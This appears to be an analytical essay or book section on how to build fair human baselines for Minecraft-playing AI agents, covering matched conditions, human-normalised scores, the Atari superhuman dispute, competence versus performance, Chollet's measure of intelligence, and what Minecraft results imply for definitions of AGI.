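The newcomer's allowance is the hardest to arrange, because telling a language model to pretend it has never played Minecraft wouldn't remove what it knows. Changing the recipes would make its knowledge of them wrong, but would leave it worse off than a real newcomer, who has no old recipes to unlearn. A fairer comparison would put the agent and experienced human players in the same altered world and tell both that the rules had changed. Another option is to invent a game that is new to everyone. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) does this with games whose hidden rules deliberately conflict with common game knowledge, and measures whether agents improve over repeated attempts.

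To compare an agent with a player who has a guide, testers should give both the same document and count the time spent reading it. Altered rules make a better test here too, because under the ordinary rules the agent may ignore the guide and answer from memory. A simpler version gives agents a recipe search that testers can switch on or off, as in *Plancraft* (2024), a set of crafting problems.

The expert's allowance needs the least preparation. The DeepMind dragon run came close to it, except that the agents' tools revealed buried blocks.

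Comparing the allowances can show how much an agent loses by having to discover the rules for itself. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with GPT-4 in altered versions of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In an altered world, cows might attack, or mining stone might produce diamonds. The score combines success rates on 22 achievements.

| World | Without written rules | With written rules |
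|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Survival and crafting rules altered | 1.3% | 9.2% |

In the altered world, giving GPT-4 the written rules raised its score by 7.9 percentage points, so most of its difficulty there came from not knowing them. With the rules, it still scored 2.4 points lower than it did in the ordinary world with written rules. GPT-4 may have kept acting on the ordinary rules, or the altered world may be harder to survive in. Having people play both worlds with the same written rules would help show which explanation is right.

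## Which humans, and matched on what

Human performance in Minecraft varies widely, so the same agent might beat a first-time player, match someone who plays every weekend, and lose badly to a speedrunner. Anyone who claims that an agent matches human performance has to specify six conditions first. The table shows how each one can skew the result.

| Condition | A choice that favours the agent | A choice that favours people |
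|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Crafting from known recipes | Building, fighting, jumping |
| Group of people | First-time players | Speedrunners |
| Interface and clock | Program calls, with the world paused | Screen, keyboard and mouse in real time |
| Experience allowed | Years of practice for the agent, an hour for the person | An altered game that is new to both |
| Statistic | The agent's best run against the median person | The agent's typical run against the human record |
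| Reliability required | One success in any number of attempts | Success almost every time |

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same task under specified conditions. Other researchers can check a claim that an agent "plays at human level" only if it includes these details. A full claim might be: "On each of these 40 tasks, playing from the screen in real time, the agent succeeded at least as often as the median of 60 weekly players, none of whom had seen the tasks before."

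The age of the human players can also matter. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They measured the variety of situations a player visited, the player's influence over the surroundings, and the novelty of the events the player observed. All three correlated with progress in both age groups, but in children, variety and influence were more closely related to progress than novelty was, a difference that averaging over all the human players could easily have hidden.

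### Skilled players and the diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues could not give a median time for making a diamond pickaxe, because their hired players made one in fewer than half of the 20-minute sessions. The median is therefore more than 20 minutes, but how much more is unknown.

The researchers also compared the players' success rates with those of their agent, VPT, after it had practised for reward.

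| Item | VPT | Hired players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues call the agent "human-level" at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds, but the human players succeeded almost five times as often at the next step, crafting a diamond pickaxe. Whether the agent matched them therefore depends on which task is compared.

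The agent got diamonds more often than the human players because it made an iron pickaxe more often. Once it had that pickaxe, it was no better at finding diamonds, with a success rate of about a quarter, compared with about 26% for the players (15 out of 57). Of the players who got a diamond, 80% also made a diamond pickaxe, but the agent did so in only about one in eight of the games where it got a diamond. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have stopped at one or two, or run out of time.

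This comparison is well matched on interface, since both sides used a keyboard and mouse in the normal game, though the agent saw a much smaller picture. It is roughly matched on time. The human percentages appear to count items obtained within ten minutes, the length of the agent's games, but the players had 20 minutes and less reason to hurry. It is not matched on experience, because the agent had practised this one task for more than 20 years of play, while the players had good general knowledge of the game.

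The size of the human sample matters too. If the 15% came from 100 independent sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, a range that includes the agent's rate. Sessions by the same person are not fully independent, so ten players with ten sessions each would give a less precise figure than 100 players with one session each.

An average can also combine very different people. A 12% success rate could mean that every player makes the pickaxe about one time in eight, or that 12 players in 100 make it every time and the rest never do. An agent with a 12% success rate would match the average in both cases, but in the second it would be better than most players and far worse than the few who can make the pickaxe.

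### Forty-five hours or seven minutes

Faldor and colleagues compare the 27 hours and 14 minutes that their four agents needed to kill the Ender Dragon with two human times. One is HowLongToBeat's median of 45 hours for the game's "main story". The other is the random-seed speedrun record of under seven minutes. The median is more than 380 times as long as the record.

Players submit their own completion times to the website HowLongToBeat, so its 45-hour figure describes people who finished, had some idea of how long they took and wanted to report it. Leaving out players who gave up makes people look faster than they are, though some finishers may have counted time spent on other things, such as 30 hours building a castle before looking for the dragon, which would make people look slower. The figure comes with no information about how experienced these players were, which difficulty they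 chose or whether they had help.

The speedrun record belongs to a specialist who has practised for this event, and it is the best of many attempts. Runners give up on a world as soon as it starts badly. A runner with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an exceptional time on each attempt has a 99% chance of getting at least one in 5,000 attempts.

The record shows what a person can do with skill, persistence and luck, but even the record holder would normally take longer in the next random world.

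The agents' time is also hard to count. Four players ran for 27 hours and 14 minutes, but each had a program running for only about 40% of that time and spent the rest waiting while the model processed results and wrote the next program. There are at least three ways to count this: about 27 hours of elapsed time, 109 player-hours in total, or 44 player-hours with a program running.

| How the agents' time is counted | Hours | Compared with 45 hours | Compared with seven minutes |
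|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 27 | 0.6 times as long | Over 230 times as long |
| Player-hours | 109 | 2.4 times as long | Over 930 times as long |
| Player-hours with a program running | 44 | About the same | Over 370 times as long |

The agents beat the typical player by 18 hours on the clock, but they needed more than twice as much play when measured in player-hours. Time on the clock ignores the advantage of having four players. Player-hours assume that four people would need four times as much play as one, which may well be wrong because they can work as a team. The third count leaves out the agents' thinking time, although nobody subtracts thinking time for a human.

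The team's 605 deaths come to about 5.6 per player-hour, but neither human figure includes deaths for comparison. Speed is also an odd measure of skill for people who were never asked to hurry. Many of the people behind the 45 hours were presumably playing for fun, while the agents had one objective from the start. Given these differences, along with the Easy difficulty and the program interface, we can't tell from either figure who played better.

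A usable baseline would not be hard to get. Teams of four regular players could start in new random worlds on Easy, with instructions to kill the dragon as quickly as they can, while the server records times and deaths. Ten teams would give a median and some idea of the spread. They would also show how many teams don't finish, which self-reported completion times leave out.

### A walkthrough is not a score

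Xie and colleagues used the full-score videos of LiveCraft's 20 default community maps to check the maps' quality, not as a human baseline. Their main results list only AI systems.

A video of a perfect run doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed or how well the player already knew the map. Someone who needs 50 attempts to record one clean run through a hard parkour course has a success rate of 2%. The agents failed to solve any default task from the screen in real time, but that result shouldn't be compared with an assumed human success rate of 100%. Most regular players would probably do much better than the agents on the early survival stages, but it's hard to guess how they would do on the hardest maps.

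Measuring people under the same rules would take time but no new technology. One person attempting all 29 default tasks would need 66 to 86 hours if every attempt ran to its time limit. Giving each person a few tasks would be more practical, as long as enough people attempt each one. Like the agents, they would get one attempt at each task, and they could not watch the videos first.

### One expert as the human reference

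KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark from November 2026, includes a score for a single human, the expert player SethBling, a video maker known for elaborate redstone machines. He came second overall across the benchmark's five categories, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but led clearly in one of them, combat.

Comparing the model with one expert, SethBling, is better than having no human comparison, and it rules out the objection that the model only beat a beginner. But one person's score doesn't show how much expert performance varies. Another expert might have come first or fourth, and SethBling might score differently on another day. The result also depends on his particular strengths, since a player who has spent years on redstone will have different skills from one who has spent years fighting other players.

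The overall order also depends on how much each category counts. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gets 90 in four categories and 30 in combat, while a person gets 70 in the four and 95 in combat. With equal weights the model wins by 78 to 75. If w is the weight on combat and the others share the rest equally, the two are level when

90(1 − w) + 30w = 70(1 − w) + 95w,

which gives w ≈ 0.235. Raising combat from 20% of the score to 24% would put the person first. Anyone who cares about fighting, or about building, has good reason to look at the categories and skip the total.

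Kradle, the company behind the benchmark, publishes a development kit for Minecraft agents. The interface in an earlier version consists entirely of text and code. The agent receives its position, health and inventory, along with a list of nearby blocks and creatures. It responds with either a ready-made command, such as one that collects a given number of blocks, or JavaScript that runs through Mineflayer. The kit's sample challenges include mining five gold blocks and surviving two minutes of zombie attacks. When several agents compete, the first to succeed wins.

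That is only indirect evidence about KradleBench, which may use a different set-up. If the models did play this way while SethBling used a keyboard and mouse, they never had to drag an item across a crafting grid or line up a pickaxe with a block, as he did. Such help would probably matter least in combat, because a fight can end before a slow model replies. That could explain SethBling's lead in combat, though a simpler explanation is that he fights well. The ranking shows that a model can outscore an expert on this set of challenges, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat him if both played from the screen.

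### The human-normalised score and the Atari dispute

Tasks have different units, so researchers often convert each result to a percentage of human performance:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

The formula that became standard in research on Atari games sets random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained their DQN agent on 49 Atari games and compared it with a professional games tester. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, played with the sound off, and had up to five minutes per attempt.

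In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. That gives

(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) ≈ 13.27,

or 1,327% of human performance. Scores like this encouraged people to call Atari agents "superhuman".

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) disputed this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* by comparing agents with human world records. They found that even the best general agents of the time were far below those records in most games. The highest possible score in Breakout is 864, and people have reached it. With 864 as the human score, DQN's result falls from 1,327% to 46%. Toromanoff and colleagues also objected to time limits, because an evaluation that stops after a few minutes gives no credit to a player who can keep going for hours.

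Two hours of practice doesn't make a tester an expert at a game. But a world record has the same weakness as the Minecraft speedrun. It is the best score anyone has recorded, while the agent's figure is an average over its attempts. Comparing the two makes the agent look worse than it would against a strong player's ordinary game. A fairer reference lies between the tester and the record, such as the average score of several experienced players under the same time limit.

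The choice of statistic matters as much on newer benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels in the benchmark, a set of puzzle games. The benchmark also has a stricter scoring rule, which divides the second-best person's action count on each level by the agent's and squares the result. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 20, 30 and 45 actions, and an agent takes 15. The agent beats the median of 20 but scores only (10/15)² ≈ 44% under the stricter rule.

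Normalising causes a further problem when researchers average over tasks. Take two Minecraft tasks:

| Task | Random play | Human | Agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs collected in ten minutes | 0 | 20 | 40 | 200% |
| Shelters finished before dark, in 100 attempts | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | | | | 100% |

An agent could average 100% of human performance across Minecraft tasks without ever building a shelter. DQN had this kind of gap on Atari games. It scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward requires a long series of correct moves, but its average across that game and Breakout is over 660%.

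One remedy is to cap each task's score at 100% before averaging, though publishing the separate scores is better still. With the cap, the agent in the table would get 50%, and an agent could average 100% only by matching the human reference on every task. The cap hides how far an agent exceeds people, but a claim to match them doesn't need that information.

A weak human score can also produce very large percentages. In Atari's Boxing, the tester beat the computer opponent by only 4.3 points on average, and random play won by 0.1. That made the denominator 4.2, so DQN's 71.8 points became 1,707%. The same would happen with a Minecraft task that people rarely complete. If newcomers get a diamond in 1% of short sessions and random play never does, an agent that gets one in 5% scores 500% despite failing in 95% of sessions. If no newcomer succeeds either, the formula divides by zero.

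### What a failure or a success reveals

Such scores don't separate competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone draws this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Someone who knows a song perfectly may still sing it badly with a sore throat. Firestone argues that when people and machines behave differently, an external constraint on one of them may be the cause, so the difference alone doesn't prove that their abilities differ.

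An agent's performance in Minecraft can understate or overstate its abilities. An agent that quits after half an hour scores close to zero, whether or not it could have finished the task. An agent that kills the dragon through Mineflayer performs well, but its success is no evidence that it can recognise a dragon on the screen. Slow typing, tiredness after six hours or an unfamiliar controller can similarly limit how well people perform.

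Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task so that both have to do the same thing. Having agents play from the screen is an attempt at the first, while the second is less common in Minecraft research but would be informative. A matching baseline for the DeepMind dragon run would be four programmers who never see the game. They would get the same text as the agents, write JavaScript for Mineflayer, read the error messages and talk through the in-game chat. They might not finish in 27 hours. For LiveCraft, people could play from still images that arrive only after each action. If they also fell off the parkour courses and got lost in the mazes, the interface would be partly responsible for the agents' low scores.

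If people do badly when they have to play Minecraft from still images, that doesn't mean they are worse at the ordinary game, and a model that beats them under this constraint has beaten them only at an unusual version of it. Both baselines are still useful. Testing people under normal conditions shows how the agent compares with players, and testing them under the constraint helps explain the difference.

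The distinction has a limit, because if every failure can be blamed on an outer constraint, no result could count against an agent. Anyone who blames the interface, or the model's habit of stopping early, should be able to name a change that would remove the obstacle and predict that the score will then rise. For GPT-6 Astra's early exits, that prediction held when the model used tools, but much less clearly when it used the screen.

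### Measuring people properly

Researchers usually describe their agents in far more detail than their human players. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI model evaluations and concluded that many were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support a comparison. They drew up a checklist for designing a baseline, recruiting people, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

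A Minecraft report that follows this advice would need to state how many people took part, how researchers found them, how long they had played before, and what they earned for taking part and for doing well. It would also cover whether they could use a wiki, whether they got a practice round, and how the researchers handled the sessions of people who gave up. Dropping those sessions would raise the human score, just as dropping Astra's early exits would raise the model's.

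It would also give the uncertainty on both sides. If the agent's success rate is p_A over n_A attempts and the human rate is p_H over n_H, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_H(1 − p_H)/n_H ).

If an agent and a group of humans each make 50 attempts and succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 20 percentage points. The agent could therefore be well below the human rate and still appear to match it. With 200 attempts each, the margin falls to about 10 points. Running the agent thousands of times doesn't help much if only a handful of people took part, because the human rate is still very uncertain. Finding "no significant difference" between an agent and eight people is therefore very weak evidence that they are equally good. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to say in advance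 how large a shortfall they would tolerate and then show that the real one is probably smaller.

All this costs money, particularly for tasks that last ten hours, but a small baseline is still useful if the paper describes it honestly. The two experts in the BASALT competition's human judging, for instance, were enough to show that people were far ahead of the 2022 agents. Precision matters more when an agent gets close to human performance.

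### Three standards

There are at least three sensible ways to set the six conditions. Each tests something different, and an agent could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

| | Newcomer's standard | Regular player's standard | Expert's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Surviving, gathering, crafting and finding the way | A broad mix, including building, fighting and helping others | The same mix at a high level of difficulty |
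| People | Those who have never played Minecraft or a similar game | Those who have played most weeks for a year or more | Proven specialists |
| Interface and clock | Screen, real-time | Screen, real-time | Screen, real-time |
| Experience | A fixed number of hours in an altered game | Whatever each side remembers, on new maps | The same, with time to prepare for the type of task |
| Statistic | Median newcomer after the same hours of play | Median player on each task | An expert's typical attempt |
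| Reliability | As often as the newcomers | As often as the players, with no total failure on a task most of them manage | As often as the experts |

The newcomer's standard is mainly about learning. First-time players are clumsy, so an agent doesn't have to play well to match them, but it has to improve at their pace, measured in hours of play, in a game whose rules it couldn't have memorised. An agent that needs more than 20 years of practice to reach a level people reach in an afternoon fails this standard, however well it plays afterwards. None of the human figures above comes from newcomers, so this standard has the least evidence.

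The regular player's standard comes closest to what most people would understand by "plays Minecraft like a human". The group has to be broad because some regular players mostly build and others mostly fight. Taking the median on each task allows for these differences, but it also compares the agent with a composite, and few real players would reach the median on every task. A softer version would require the agent to reach the median on only as many tasks as a typical regular player does.

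The same problem is sharper with experts, because someone who excels at one part of the game may not excel at others. A speedrun record holder may be an ordinary builder, and a redstone expert may die early in an arena. If the benchmark compares the agent with a different specialist on each task, the agent could lose every comparison and still be a better all-round player than any of them. If it uses one person throughout, as KradleBench does, the agent could win overall without being the best at anything. Both results are worth reporting, but only the comparison with specialists can support the claim that an agent plays each part of the game at expert level.

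All three standards are based on playing through the screen, because that is how people play the game. An agent that works through programs can be compared, under each standard, with people who also write programs. A newcomer would then be someone who can code but has never seen Mineflayer, and an expert would be someone who has built bots with it for years.

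## Whether success in Minecraft indicates general competence

Most researchers who test agents in Minecraft hope to learn how those agents would do elsewhere. The case for treating success in the game as a sign of general competence has three premises:

1. Minecraft demands planning, exploration, perception and recovery from failure.
2. An agent cannot succeed widely in the game without these abilities.
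3. An agent that shows these abilities in the game can also use them in other settings.

Researchers rarely make the whole argument, but they do assert parts of it. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Minecraft as one of several open-world games that "require a broad range of skills". Faldor and colleagues go further, likening the dragon run to complex software and business work and arguing that the teamwork, resilience and persistence it took would also make agents dependable partners for people.

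Success in Minecraft is only limited evidence of competence at other work. If killing the Ender Dragon and maintaining a company's software both take persistence, then an agent that kills the dragon gives us one less reason to expect it to fail at the software job. But that job also takes skills the game doesn't test, such as working out what a vague bug report means.

The Gemini agents were general-purpose coding agents that entered the game with the tools they use for software work, including version control and a shell. Their win is direct evidence that programming abilities can carry over to Minecraft, but only indirect evidence of transfer in the other direction.

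The skills Minecraft requires also depend on the set-up. An agent that receives a list of nearby blocks needs very little perception, and one that already has the ore's location needs little exploration.

### Can an agent succeed without these abilities?

Success is good evidence of an ability only if agents without it usually fail. Suppose that half of all agents can plan well, and that 60% of the planners and 5% of the others finish some task. Among the agents that finish, the share that can plan is

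(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 92%.

If every agent has ready-made routines, so that 90% of the planners and 75% of the others finish, the share of planners among the finishers falls to about 55%, barely above the 50% the tester started with.

LiveCraft reports that ready-made routines let agents nearly solve the survival stages but helped them much less on the community maps. Xie and colleagues conclude that "task-specific tools alone do not make a general agent".

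An agent could also succeed by recalling facts about the game instead of planning, and the dragon run gives mixed evidence on this. Any guide to Minecraft explains that the crystals heal the dragon, and Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about the game. Yet the team was about 21 hours into the run, and had been in the End for more than seven, when one agent pointed this out. The dragon killed the players 69 times in all. An agent only following a remembered guide would have been much quicker, but the delay also suggests that the team planned poorly.

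Other episodes are harder to explain by recall. When one player drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents sent a teammate the exact spot and the minute at which the Eyes would disappear. The teammate collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Nineteen minutes into the run, another agent had warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four agents used a helper function with the fix, in 655 programs altogether. The quirk may be documented online, but where the Eyes fell could not have been in any guide. Faldor and colleagues therefore have good evidence of recovery from failure, at least in this run.

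The word "widely" in the second premise also matters, because an agent can rely more on routines and memory to reach the dragon by one route than to complete a broad mix of tasks. Narrow success can also be misleading, since agents that complete most small, single tasks often fail when the instructions leave out a necessary step.

### Chollet's objection: skill for sale

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enormous amounts of data. The system may still be no better at learning anything new. Developers have used both methods in Minecraft. Zhu and colleagues wrote scripts for their agent's basic actions, and VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video and about 27 years of practice.

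Chollet thinks people misjudge machines because they infer general intelligence from skill at one task, which works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general ability to learn it and could have learned many other things instead. A chess program acquired its skill differently, and the intelligence involved may belong to the engineers who wrote it. He concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence". The only exception he allows is the task of learning new skills in many different areas.

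He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the technical detail, the measure rises with the ratio

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over the tasks that the system learns to do. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far a task goes beyond what the system already knows. By this measure, a child who gets a first diamond after a few weekends can be more intelligent than an agent that gets diamonds more often after decades of play. Language models are hard to place on the scale, because nobody knows how much useful information about Minecraft they absorbed in training.

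Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is the end goal. For example, someone who only wants a bot to collect iron doesn't need to care how it learned.

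A defender of Minecraft can reply that skill gets harder to buy as the test gets broader, especially if the tasks are unseen. Suppose developers have bought perfect skill at 80% of the tasks players might set and none at the rest. If testers draw 20 tasks at random, the chance that the agent passes all of them is

0.8^20 ≈ 1%.

Chollet argues that a long list of tasks doesn't do much to test general competence if developers know it in advance, because they can prepare for every item. He wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. A fresh Minecraft world is new to the agent, but its developers know that the world will contain trees, caves and iron. An agent that copes with it shows what he calls local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. A request that nobody foresaw would test for broad generalisation, and an entirely unfamiliar kind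 of task would test for an even stronger form.

Passing a broad range of tasks is therefore good evidence of general competence in hand-built agents. It is weaker evidence for language models, because their training text covers so much that developers may have given them skill at a task without knowing it. If that text raises the share of familiar tasks from 80% to 99%, the chance of passing all 20 rises to 82%. For these models, breadth is convincing only when the tasks are missing from the training text, as they are when testers change the game's rules.

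### Carrying skills from other games into Minecraft

SIMA 2 was a direct test of whether skills carry over between games. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. The training covered seven commercial games, including *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*, and three research environments, but not Minecraft. The agent played from the screen with a keyboard and mouse and received no privileged information.

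For the Minecraft test, the team chose 50 MineDojo tasks that involve fighting, gathering or making tools, and ran each from 15 starting situations. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50, including collecting coal and fighting zombies. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed two: harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

If a task counts as completed after one success in 15 attempts, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would complete about 27 of the 50 tasks. As with item coverage, completing 26 tasks therefore doesn't mean that the agent succeeds in half its attempts.

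The team also tested newcomers, which most Minecraft comparisons don't do. The participants had played video games but never Minecraft, and they received written instructions on the controls and main rules. On 16 of the tasks, the newcomers succeeded in about 19% of first attempts. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the game within two or three tasks. It suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing the game for the first time, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. The 19% is a success rate, so it isn't comparable with the 26 out of 50.

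SIMA 1 had also trained on a range of 3D games but could do almost nothing in Minecraft, so practice at other games was not enough. Gemini models without the game training succeeded at only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of tasks in the ten training worlds, so general knowledge was not enough there either. SIMA 2 had both game training and Gemini's general knowledge, and its team acknowledges that part of its success in Minecraft may come from text about the game in Gemini's training data. General-purpose models have improved since then. GPT-6 Astra found its way through most of the *Mine Odyssey* buildings using screenshots and a map.

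All this is evidence that skills carry over into Minecraft, but the argument depends on skills carrying over from games to other settings. The SIMA Team tested one version of that and found no improvement. After the game training, the model's scores fell by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the original model. The team calls these losses minor, which seems generous for the science result. Retraining a model on very different data often damages older skills, so the losses don't show that games are bad for reasoning.

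### Portal, and whether abilities go together

General-purpose models have also finished other games. In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play *Portal*, Valve's 3D puzzle game. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*, Astra finished it without a walkthrough in about 24 hours and 3,300 tool calls, for under $600. A modified tool froze the game whenever Astra needed to think, so slow reactions mattered much less than in normal play. CozyBlaze does not call the run a benchmark.

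*Portal* came out in 2007 and solutions are all over the internet, although Notebookcheck describes it as an unfamiliar environment. It is also more forgiving than Minecraft, because it leads the player from one puzzle to the next. The player never has to decide which continent to search or risk losing a day's work. Astra's *Portal* run makes it less likely that its poor results in Minecraft came from an inability to handle 3D games at all, but it doesn't show that an agent good at one game will be good at the other.

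To test whether success in Minecraft indicates general competence, researchers could score many agents on Minecraft and on other tasks, and check whether the scores are correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar comparison among tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, using results from 39 language models. In humans, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Among the models, scores on all 28 pairings of eight tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On a set of four tests, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024.

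Models that are good at one thing have tended to be good at others, though perhaps less reliably in recent years. The evidence for the decline is thin because the last figure comes from just four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. The correlations arise partly because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills rise together. None of the tests behind these correlations was a game. Within LiveCraft, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second of four models on the survival stages and last on the default community maps when playing from the screen in real time.

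### Can a bad score refute general ability?

It is also risky to conclude from a poor Minecraft score that a model lacks general ability, as some people do. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 out of 100 on LiveCraft's default tasks when playing from the screen in real time, yet it has scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline.

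Astra's result depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. With ARC Prize's default version, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and its best score was 62.7%. The version that produced 99.9% uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. At medium effort, the setting that Xie and colleagues used in LiveCraft, Astra scored 38.6% with the default version and 98.4% with the other.

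ARC Prize reports both because the default software lets readers compare models on equal terms, while the other version shows what a model can do with its maker's features. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra came five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on a broader index of benchmarks, so a near-perfect score on one test didn't make it the best model overall.

A low Minecraft score can have several causes besides a lack of general ability. Astra abandoned many of its LiveCraft runs and had to play from occasional still images. It did far better with Basic tools and a paused world, so its performance from the screen understates its competence at much of the game. General ability also doesn't guarantee success at every task, just as a clever person may play a video game badly the first time.

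The score refutes the narrower claim that Astra can play Minecraft well from the screen under those conditions. If Astra kept failing after testers had dealt with the early stopping and the coarse controls, that would be some evidence against the broader claims too.

Neither benchmark can replace the other, because they are difficult for different reasons.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | LiveCraft, screen in real time |
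|---|---|---|
| Rules | The player has to discover them | Mostly well documented, though community maps add their own |
| Goal | The player has to infer it | The agent receives it at the start |
| World | Small, closed and predictable | Large, open and partly random |
| Clock | The game waits for each move | The world keeps running |
| Main difficulty | Working out how the game works | Seeing, moving and remembering for hours |

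### Where Minecraft fits in two definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. A Minecraft result would count very differently under two of the best-known attempts to make the term measurable.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance and its generality separately. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can also reach a high level on a narrow range of tasks, as the Go program AlphaGo did.

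Under this framework, killing the dragon is one achievement in one game. It might earn a high narrow rating, but nobody can say which rating until skilled players have tried the same task under the same conditions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" among the framework's principles, so it wouldn't matter that the agents won by writing programs. The Decoder adds that test tasks should be ones people value in real life, and that the ability to learn new tasks is essential for generality. Helping another player build a bridge or coping with altered rules would therefore be more informative than another dragon kill.

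*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten areas drawn from research on human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

Minecraft is not a separate component of this score. Planning, the ability that Faldor and colleagues emphasise, counts for 1%, which GPT-5 already received. Storing new long-term memories counts for 10%, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. The Gemini agents worked around this kind of weakness by writing notes. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because systems can solve broad tasks through such "compensatory strategies", so killing the dragon would add little or nothing to a system's score.

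| | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Performance against skilled adults, and range of tasks | Ten areas of human mental ability |
| Credit for killing the dragon | One task among many | None directly |
| Whether the method matters | No | Yes, if it covers for a missing ability |
| What poor screen play might reveal | One weak task | Weak vision, memory or speed |

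Both approaches have gaps that matter for Minecraft. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ten-area definition treats breadth as covering many areas and does not require a system to cope with new conditions. The definition also leaves open whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when prompted. That would matter for a model like Astra, which might play much longer if a tester kept telling it to continue. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels framework, finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and Minecraft benchmarks have both problems.

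### Has OpenAI already reached AGI?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra itself meets the definition. The case for his view rests on the breadth of Astra's abilities. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and the model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

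Sceptics can cite ARC Prize, which calls Astra's results a major milestone but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed, predictable rules and a narrow format, and it said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Axios questions whether Astra can do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

How much Minecraft matters to this dispute depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means matching skilled adults on most tasks, one game can't settle it. ARC Prize's stricter standard requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Millions of children have learned to play Minecraft from the screen, so by that standard a lasting failure there would count against Astra. The runs Astra abandoned are poor evidence of such a failure. A better example for the sceptic is the ten-hour LiveCraft run that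 Astra played to the end. It played from the screen, with the world paused while it thought, and reached only 12 of the 76 checkpoints.
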